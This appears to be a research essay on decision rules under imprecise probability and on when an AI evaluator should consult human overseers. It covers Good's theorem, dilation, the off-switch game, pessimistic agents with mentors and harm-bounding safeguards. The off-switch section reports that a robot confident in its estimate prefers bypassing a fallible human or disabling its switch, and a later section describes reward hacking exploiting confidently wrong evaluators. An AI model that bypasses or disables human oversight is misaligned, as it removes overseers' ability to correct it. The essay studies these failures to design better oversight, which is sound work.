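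The credal planner was tested on a simulated driving task. A short route to the target crosses three hazardous cells and ends in a crash in about 27 percent of drives, but it is still better on average than a long, safe detour. Each planner used a fixed record of past drives that covered the safe cells thoroughly and the hazardous ones only a few times. A planner that maximized expected reward always took the short route. A planner that was averse to disasters but relied on single estimates also took it when the record contained no crash, because it then estimated the crash probability as zero. The credal planner never crashed. It avoided the hazardous cells at first because its credal set was wide, and after crashes appeared in the record because the risk was known.

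Comparing the two disaster-averse planners usefully isolates the contribution of the credal set, but the experiment favors the planner that uses it. Only the dangerous cells were poorly recorded, so avoiding unfamiliar cells could never be a mistake. An evaluator with the same rule would withhold U whether people would have loved the poem or hated it. A fairer test would include unfamiliar cells that turn out to be safe shortcuts, and would measure what the planner loses by avoiding them.

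In a label-prediction task on medical images, the rule either reduced the average of the worst losses or matched the best alternative at every tail setting tested. It raised the average loss only slightly on clean images. The rule converts each credal set into one forecast in this task, but for an evaluator that step can discard the information the set was meant to preserve. Ordinary maximin with the logarithmic loss chooses the member of the set with the highest entropy, which is 50 percent for both S and U, although the set for U is far wider. An evaluator that passed on only this forecast would again describe S and U identically, so it has to keep the whole set until it chooses between releasing, withholding and asking.

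## What these rules imply for consulting a human overseer

Asking a person is useful only if the answer could change what the evaluator does. The release-withhold-ask example assumed that asking reveals the approval rate exactly, but an overseer usually gives one judgment. Suppose the evaluator starts with a flat belief about the approval rate of U, the poem in an unseen language. One approval raises its forecast to 67 percent and makes releasing the poem worth 2 × 2/3 − 1 = 1/3. One disapproval makes withholding better. Approval and disapproval are equally likely, so a single opinion is worth 0.167 before any fee. Ten opinions are worth 0.227 and unlimited opinions 0.25. If the first reader knows the language, that one opinion provides two thirds of the possible benefit.

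One more opinion on S, the response on which a thousand people split evenly, is worth about 0.0005. More votes can't settle whose preferences should count, which is the open question about S. In the college-admissions example of Siththaranjan and colleagues, they would only confirm that most customers would rather not hear about the Pell Grant. Someone with the authority has to decide whether a large loss to a few students outweighs a small gain to everyone else. That decision can cover thousands of similar responses, so it makes sense to treat it as policy and not as another item to be rated. Sometimes the chatbot can avoid the decision by asking the user, for example, whether they want a short answer or a thorough one.

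An overseer can therefore provide evidence or make the decision. If an evaluator reports only its total uncertainty, there is no way to tell from the report which of these is needed.

### Good's theorem

The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never lowers the expected utility of someone who has a single probability distribution, updates it by Bayes' rule and maximizes expected utility. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, points out two forerunners, an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Hosiasson.

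The proof compares two orders of doing the same arithmetic. Without the information, the agent averages each act's value over the possible answers and picks the act with the highest average. With the information, it picks the best act for each answer, and its expected value is the average of those best values. The average of the maximums can't be lower than the maximum of the averages. Here is the calculation for one opinion on U:

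| | Reader approves (chance 1/2) | Reader disapproves (chance 1/2) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 1/3 | −1/3 | 0 |
| Withhold | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Best act for each answer | 1/3 | 0 | 1/6 |

If the same act is best whatever the answer, the two averages are equal and the information is worth nothing.

Evidence is "free" in Good's sense if learning it doesn't change the acts' outcomes. Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?*, give the example of someone who offers to name the murderer before you decide whether to read a detective novel. That information isn't free, because it spoils the book. For an evaluator, an overseer's answer isn't free if the user has to wait a day for it.

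Ahmed and Salow argue in *Don't Look Now* that the theorem may be false even where it seems to apply. They would replace "look before you leap" with the advice to make your act depend on the answer to a question, and to look only when looking is a way of doing that. On either view, there is little reason to ask another rater about S.

### When a free answer does harm

Good's theorem can fail for an agent with a credal set, usually because of dilation, in which a precise probability becomes imprecise whatever the agent learns. Wasserman and Seidenfeld (1994) note that dilation conflicts with the theorem in *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference*.

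Suppose someone tosses two coins separately. Coin X is fair, and coin Y lands heads with an unknown probability y, which could be anything from 0 to 1. You learn only whether the two coins matched. They match if both land heads, with probability y/2, or both land tails, with probability (1 − y)/2. These add up to 1/2 for every y. So

P(X heads, given a match) = (y/2) / (1/2) = y

P(X heads, given no match) = ((1 − y)/2) / (1/2) = 1 − y

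Before the answer, the probability that X landed heads was exactly one half. After either answer, it could be anything from 0 to 1.

The same thing could happen to an evaluator. If a randomly chosen person's verdicts on S and U are independent, and the evaluator then learns that they match, its forecast of the verdict on S widens from 50 percent to the whole range from 0 to 100 percent.

An agent that follows maximin expected utility can now take a bet that wins 3 if X lands heads and loses 1 if it lands tails. Bradley and Steele use these stakes in an equivalent example with urns. Without the answer, the bet's expected value is exactly (3 − 1)/2 = 1, so the agent accepts it. With the answer, the bet's lowest expected value is −1, whether or not the coins matched, so the agent refuses and gets 0. If it can foresee this, it will pay any amount below 1 to avoid hearing the answer. The same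 happens whenever the possible win is larger than the possible loss. If the win is smaller, the agent refuses the bet with or without the answer, so it has no reason to avoid the answer.

The answer is harmful because the agent can't commit itself. A plan to accept the bet regardless of the answer is worth 1 for every y, but an agent following maximin will abandon it once it has heard the answer. Bradley and Steele compare this with Odysseus, who has himself tied to the mast because he can't trust his later self near the sirens.

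They also describe the credal set as a committee, with one member for each probability distribution. Each member would want to hear the answer if it alone made the later choice. If y is 1, for example, the member would bet only after a match and expect 1.5. But the whole committee makes that choice, and under maximin it chooses not to bet.

Some philosophers think dilation shows that credal sets are a bad model of belief. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities*, Roger White argues that if you know your probability for heads will soon range from 0 to 1, it should already do so. One reply is that the two possible answers lead to different credal sets with the same range. The distributions that favor heads are those with a high y after a match and those with a low y after a mismatch. An evaluator that stored only the range would lose this difference,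 so it couldn't use later evidence about coin Y to narrow its forecast for X.

Bradley and Steele prove that under maximality, the agent never has to avoid free evidence. For any committee member, the choices still permissible after the overseer answers include the ones that member would have made alone, and by Good's theorem those are worth at least as much as not learning. Not learning therefore can't be better under any distribution, so maximality permits learning. The same holds for E-admissibility, but both rules also permit the agent to pay to avoid evidence. Bradley and Steele think no plausible rule for credal sets does better.

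They trace the difference to the axioms. Maximin ranks every act but replaces the classical independence axiom with a weaker one, Gilboa and Schmeidler's certainty-independence. Maximality leaves some pairs of acts unranked. An agent that ranks every act but violates independence strongly enough to reverse a preference will sometimes accept a lower reward to avoid information.

This is a reason for an evaluator not to use maximin to decide whether to ask. It could use the worst case to choose between releasing and withholding, and a different rule, such as expected value, to choose its questions. Asking directly whether people approve of U would also avoid oblique answers that cause dilation. Direct answers would narrow a credal set that starts from complete ignorance only if the evaluator also had a rule for discarding members, such as relative likelihood.

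### Elga's two bets

A related objection concerns consistency over time. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, asks us to imagine a person who cares only about money and will be offered two bets in quick succession:

- Bet A loses $10 if it rains tomorrow and wins $15 otherwise.
- Bet B wins $15 if it rains tomorrow and loses $10 otherwise.

The person knows both bets are coming and won't learn anything about the weather between them. Accepting both guarantees a gain of $5, so rejecting both must be a mistake. Someone who assigns a single probability to rain never rejects both, because Bet A is attractive when that probability is below 60 percent and Bet B when it is above 40 percent.

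Suppose instead that the probability of rain could be anything from 10 to 80 percent. Bet A is then worth between −$5 and $12.50, and Bet B between −$7.50 and $10. Under rules like Levi's and Walley's, the person may reject either bet when it is offered, and so may reject both.

Elga considers several ways to rule this out. The person could evaluate every bet at the midpoint of the range, 45 percent, but a precise betting rule defeats the purpose of an imprecise belief. Rejecting Bet A could narrow the range to 60 to 80 percent, but then the person's view of the weather would change without any evidence. The person could also plan to accept Bet B after rejecting Bet A. But by then the payoffs of Bet B are the same as if Bet A had never been offered, and Elga sees no reason for someone who cares only about money to treat the two situations differently. He concludes that perfectly rational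 people have precise probabilities.

Maximin turned out to be a counterexample. In *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012), Elga accepts an argument made by Teddy Seidenfeld, and independently by Nils-Eric Sahlin and Paul Weirich. A person who follows maximin can predict that they would accept Bet B after accepting Bet A, and reject Bet B after rejecting Bet A. Bet A alone is risky, but the two bets together guarantee $5, so they accept both. Elga adds that maximin sometimes requires paying to avoid relevant information.

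Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, also argues that Elga's case falls short. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, reject Elga's assumptions about sequences of choices as too strong and defend rules under which rejecting both bets is permissible but not required. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article adds that even if no good decision rule existed, credal sets could still describe belief accurately.

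I think the replies succeed against Elga's general conclusion, but credal sets still have a real drawback. Maximin avoids the mistake with the two bets but can require an agent to refuse free evidence. Maximality and E-admissibility never require that refusal, but they permit the mistake.

Maximin secures the certain gain from taking both bets only if the evaluator foresees the second bet. It may not, because an evaluator usually scores one response at a time. An evaluator that applied maximin to each bet in isolation would reject Bet A because of the possible $5 loss and Bet B because of the possible $7.50 loss, and so miss the certain gain.

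### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) applies the logic of Good's theorem to AI oversight. A robot can take an action worth u to a human, switch itself off for a value of 0, or announce the action and wait for the human to let it proceed or switch it off. The robot's goal is to maximize value for the human, but it is uncertain about u.

A perfectly rational human lets the action proceed exactly when u is positive, so waiting is worth the average of u with negative values counted as 0. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting for such a human is never worse than the robot's other options, and is strictly better if the robot thinks u could be either positive or negative. If u is uniform from −1 to 1, the gain from waiting is 0.25, the same as the value of unlimited opinions on U.

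Real overseers make mistakes. In a second version of the game, the human lets the action proceed with probability 1/(1 + e^(−u/k)), where a larger k means more mistakes. With k = 0.5, the human wrongly blocks an action worth 0.5 about 27 percent of the time, and wrongly allows one worth −0.5 equally often. If the robot's belief about u is Gaussian with mean m and standard deviation s, the gain from waiting is

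s² × (average slope of the human's response to u) − |m| × (chance that the human overrules the robot's best guess)

The first term rewards the robot for consulting someone whose choices track u. The second is what it would lose if the human overruled it at random. These are the gains for a robot whose best guess is 0.5:

| Robot's standard deviation | Perfect human | Human with k = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
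| 1 | 0.198 | 0.10 |
| 0.25 | 0.002 | −0.12 |
| 0.1 | 0.000000005 | −0.13 |

The robot defers to the fallible human only in the first row; in the other two, it expects to do better by bypassing the human. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) finds the same pattern in a version where the robot estimates the human's utilities from a signal. The robot never disables the switch when the human is fully rational, but when the human's rationality is limited, it leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain, and even that may not be enough.

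In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the correct Bayesian amount. More uncertainty strengthened its reason to wait but made it less useful, especially when it had many actions to choose from, so making the robot as uncertain as possible isn't a solution. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also assume that the human is the robot's only source of information. A robot that could learn about u elsewhere might disable the switch before doing so.

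This game requires the robot's uncertainty to be about something the human knows. That requirement is reasonable when the robot serves one person. For S, an individual overseer knows their own opinion but has no better idea than the evaluator of what the population thinks.

Whether the robot consults the human also depends on its decision rule. Suppose it follows maximin and knows only that u is between −1 and 1. With a perfect human, waiting and switching itself off both have a worst-case value of 0, so the robot has no reason to prefer waiting. With the fallible human, the worst-case value of waiting is about −0.14, because the human might approve something bad. The robot then switches itself off without asking. This is safe, but the human learns nothing about the proposed action and gets no benefit from it.

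### A pessimistic agent with a mentor

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, combine worst-case planning with a separate rule for consulting a human overseer. Their idealized agent assigns a probability to each model in a countable list of world models. It selects the most probable models until their combined probability exceeds a chosen threshold, such as 95 percent. It then follows the plan with the highest worst-case expected reward across those models.

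Because pessimism discourages trying anything new, the agent can hand a decision to a mentor, such as a human. To decide whether to defer, it samples one model of the world and one of the mentor according to their probabilities, and calculates how well the mentor would do in that world. It defers if this value exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random positive amount, or if its own worst-case value is zero.

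A one-step version shows how this differs from pure maximin. Let releasing a response be worth its approval rate p, and let withholding it be worth 0.5. Suppose the agent is sure that the mentor releases exactly the responses that most people would like. If the random amount is uniform between 0 and 2 and p is uniform within its range, the agent defers about 6 percent of the time on U and 0.4 percent on S. A pure maximin agent would never give up any value to ask about either. The agent here still chooses its own actions by the worst case, but it uses the weights on the models to decide when to ask.

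Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and that its chance of deferring goes to zero. It can also do better. If the mentor chooses between two actions by tossing a coin and one action yields more reward, the agent will come to choose that action more than half the time.

Their main safety result concerns events that have never happened. For any such event E that is simple enough for the agent's models to detect, the probability that the agent never causes E for the first time by itself is at least

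1 − (1 − β)/w

where β is the share of belief that the agent takes into account, and w is the prior probability of a model that matches the true world until E happens and then predicts zero reward forever. As long as E hasn't happened, this gloomy model and the true one make identical predictions, so no observation can favor one over the other. If the gloomy model is among those considered, any plan that causes E immediately has a worst-case value of zero. The agent will choose something else or call the mentor.

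The formula can require extreme pessimism. If w is one in a thousand, a β of 95 percent gives a negative number, which guarantees nothing. For a 99 percent guarantee, β must be 99.999 percent. Having the mentor make all the decisions for a period before the agent takes over can help by raising the probability of the true model.

The proofs assume that the true world is on the agent's list, that the mentor's behavior is on a similar list, and that the agent can do exact Bayesian updating, which is infeasible except for very simple lists. The guarantee doesn't cover events that the mentor causes, and it doesn't distinguish good novelties from bad ones. A sufficiently pessimistic evaluator might not release a poem in a new language until a person had done so, even if nearly everyone would enjoy it.

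### A bound on harm

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, 2024) proposes a related safeguard that checks another system's proposed acts. For each act, the safeguard finds the highest probability of harm under any theory that remains plausible, and it can block the act if that probability is too high. If the true theory is among the plausible ones, the true probability of harm can't exceed this maximum.

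It is hard to keep the true theory in the set without knowing which one it is. Cohen and Hutter's proof handles this with an inequality. When an agent updates by Bayes' rule, the chance that the true theory's probability ever falls below a fraction d of its starting value is at most d. If the true theory starts at 1 percent and d is 0.05, then with at least 95 percent probability it never falls below 0.05 percent. A safeguard that keeps every theory above that level will therefore keep the true one with at least 95 percent probability.

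The bound produces many false alarms. A theory with a probability of 0.1 percent would stay in the set, and if it predicted certain harm, the bound would be 100 percent, although the average probability of harm might be only slightly above 0.1 percent. Sending blocked acts to a person would recover some of the lost value, but the person would have to examine many harmless acts. The bound also depends on the true theory being on the list from the start.

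### Which cases to refer

A practical system has neither a complete list of theories nor unlimited overseers, so it needs an estimate of what each question is worth. Suppose the evaluator's belief about a response is a Beta distribution centered on one half, with a total evidence of M votes. One more opinion is then worth

1/(2(M + 1))

This is 1/6 for the flat belief, where M = 2. With a fee of 0.1, asking for one more opinion is worthwhile only if M is below 4. After one approval and one disapproval of U, M is exactly 4, so a third opinion would be worth exactly the fee.

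The size of the ignorance estimate therefore matters as much as the ranking. An evidential network with a penalty weight λ of 0.01 is trained toward M = 102 for any evenly split forecast, so it would assign a value of 0.005 to an opinion on U and never query the overseer about it. With λ = 1, the target is M = 3 and the value is 0.125, so the network would still query the overseer about S after a thousand votes.

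If the number of questions is fixed in advance, the evaluator only needs a good ranking of the responses. With 100 responses like S, 100 like U, and a budget of 100 questions, asking only about the U responses gains about 16.7 in total. An evaluator that ranks by total uncertainty can't tell the two groups apart and would gain about half as much, 8.4.

Lail's test with sentence pairs partly supports this calculation. Ranking by estimated ignorance worked better than ranking by entropy, but counting labels worked about as well as estimating ignorance. A filter like Inoshita and Ueno's, which rejected divisive faces more readily than corrupted ones, would send S to the overseers and keep U.

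Developers could refer cases to a stronger language-model judge first, since people's time is expensive. A stronger judge may be able to read the poem, which would help with U, but it has no special authority to decide whose preferences count for S. It may also share the evaluator's mistakes if the two learned from similar data.

### When the evaluator is confidently wrong

All these schemes consult too rarely when the evaluator is confident but wrong. Suppose the evaluator forecasts 90 percent approval for a response that only 10 percent of people would approve of, and the evaluator's credal set runs from 85 to 95 percent. Releasing the response seems to be worth at least 0.7, so maximin, minimax regret, maximality and expected value all recommend releasing it without consulting the overseer, even though its true value is −0.8.

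The robot in the off-switch game has the same problem. With a best guess of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1, it expects to gain five billionths from consulting a perfect human, so any larger penalty for asking would stop it, whatever the action's actual value. The theorems about the pessimistic agent and the harm bound exclude such cases by assuming that the true model is on the list with a reasonable prior probability. If every model on the list shares an error, as the members of an ensemble can, even the most pessimistic one may be far too optimistic.

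Responses that the evaluator confidently overrates are neither penalized nor referred to the human overseer, so reward hacking makes them more common than they would be among randomly chosen responses.

One partial remedy is to send randomly chosen responses to people, whatever the evaluator reports. If 2 percent of the responses it confidently approves are bad, checking 150 of them at random gives a 95 percent chance of finding at least one bad response. Each check may need more than one vote. Suppose 10 percent of people disapprove of the good responses and 90 percent disapprove of the bad ones. The chance that a response is bad is then 16 percent after one disapproval and 62 percent after two. The checks should also use the language model's current responses, because its output drifts during training.

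The pessimistic agent eventually stops consulting its mentor, which is reasonable only if its list of hypotheses includes the true one. A developer who can't assume this needs to keep checking at least some fixed fraction of responses. In this example, checking one response in a hundred at a fee of 0.1 adds an average of 0.001 per response, while the hidden errors cause an average loss of 0.016. The checks would be worthwhile if they led the developer to remove more than a sixteenth of the errors.
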